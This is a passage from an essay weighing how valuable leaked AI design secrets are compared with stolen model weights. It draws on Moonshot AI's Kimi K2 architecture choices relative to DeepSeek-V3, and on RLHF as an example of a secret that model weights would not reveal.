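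Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain how such secrets could be worth more than a model. Stolen weights give a thief one model that works right away, while a better method can improve every model the thief trains. They cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. But a thief needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers to profit from a method.

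The experience of the Chinese company Moonshot AI supports parts of both views. Its engineer Shaowei Liu wrote in 2025 that before training the model Kimi K2, Moonshot tested many changes to DeepSeek-V3's published architecture, and the best variants only matched the original. Moonshot was already taking risks with a larger model and the Muon optimiser, so it chose not to add an unproven architecture. DeepSeek's design was valuable to Moonshot because it had worked at full scale, which small experiments can't establish. If DeepSeek had kept the design secret, a leak would have reduced Moonshot's risk. Since DeepSeek had published it, a leak of a similar design from another company would have added little.

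Liu also shows that a rival reading only the files could see a developer's design changes but not the reasons for them. Kimi K2's configuration differs from DeepSeek-V3's in four settings. Moonshot increased the number of experts from 256 to 384, halved the number of attention heads to 64, kept ordinary feed-forward matrices only in the first layer, and stopped dividing the experts into groups. The extra experts improved the model but added about 2.5 gigabytes to the data that each chip had to read from memory in a generation step. Using fewer attention heads saved about 5 gigabytes and, in experiments, made the model only slightly worse. Liu warns readers against copying the settings blindly, because the calculation depended on Moonshot's own chips.

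The value of a leaked architecture therefore depends on whether closed developers have designs that are clearly better than the published ones. Judging by gpt-oss, they may not, since its architecture is close to those of other open models. But OpenAI knew everyone would see the design and may have kept its best ideas out. Some of the most valuable secrets also aren't architectural. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made language models much more useful. A rival that learned of it before publication could have improved any language model it trained, but the weights of a model trained this way wouldn't have shown how the method worked.

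A stolen design can also become outdated quickly. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and those of K3.1 Pro 14 weeks later, in November. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026) that between the two releases, the company replaced the attention mechanism in 24 of the model's 93 layers with a version of DeepSeek Sparse Attention.
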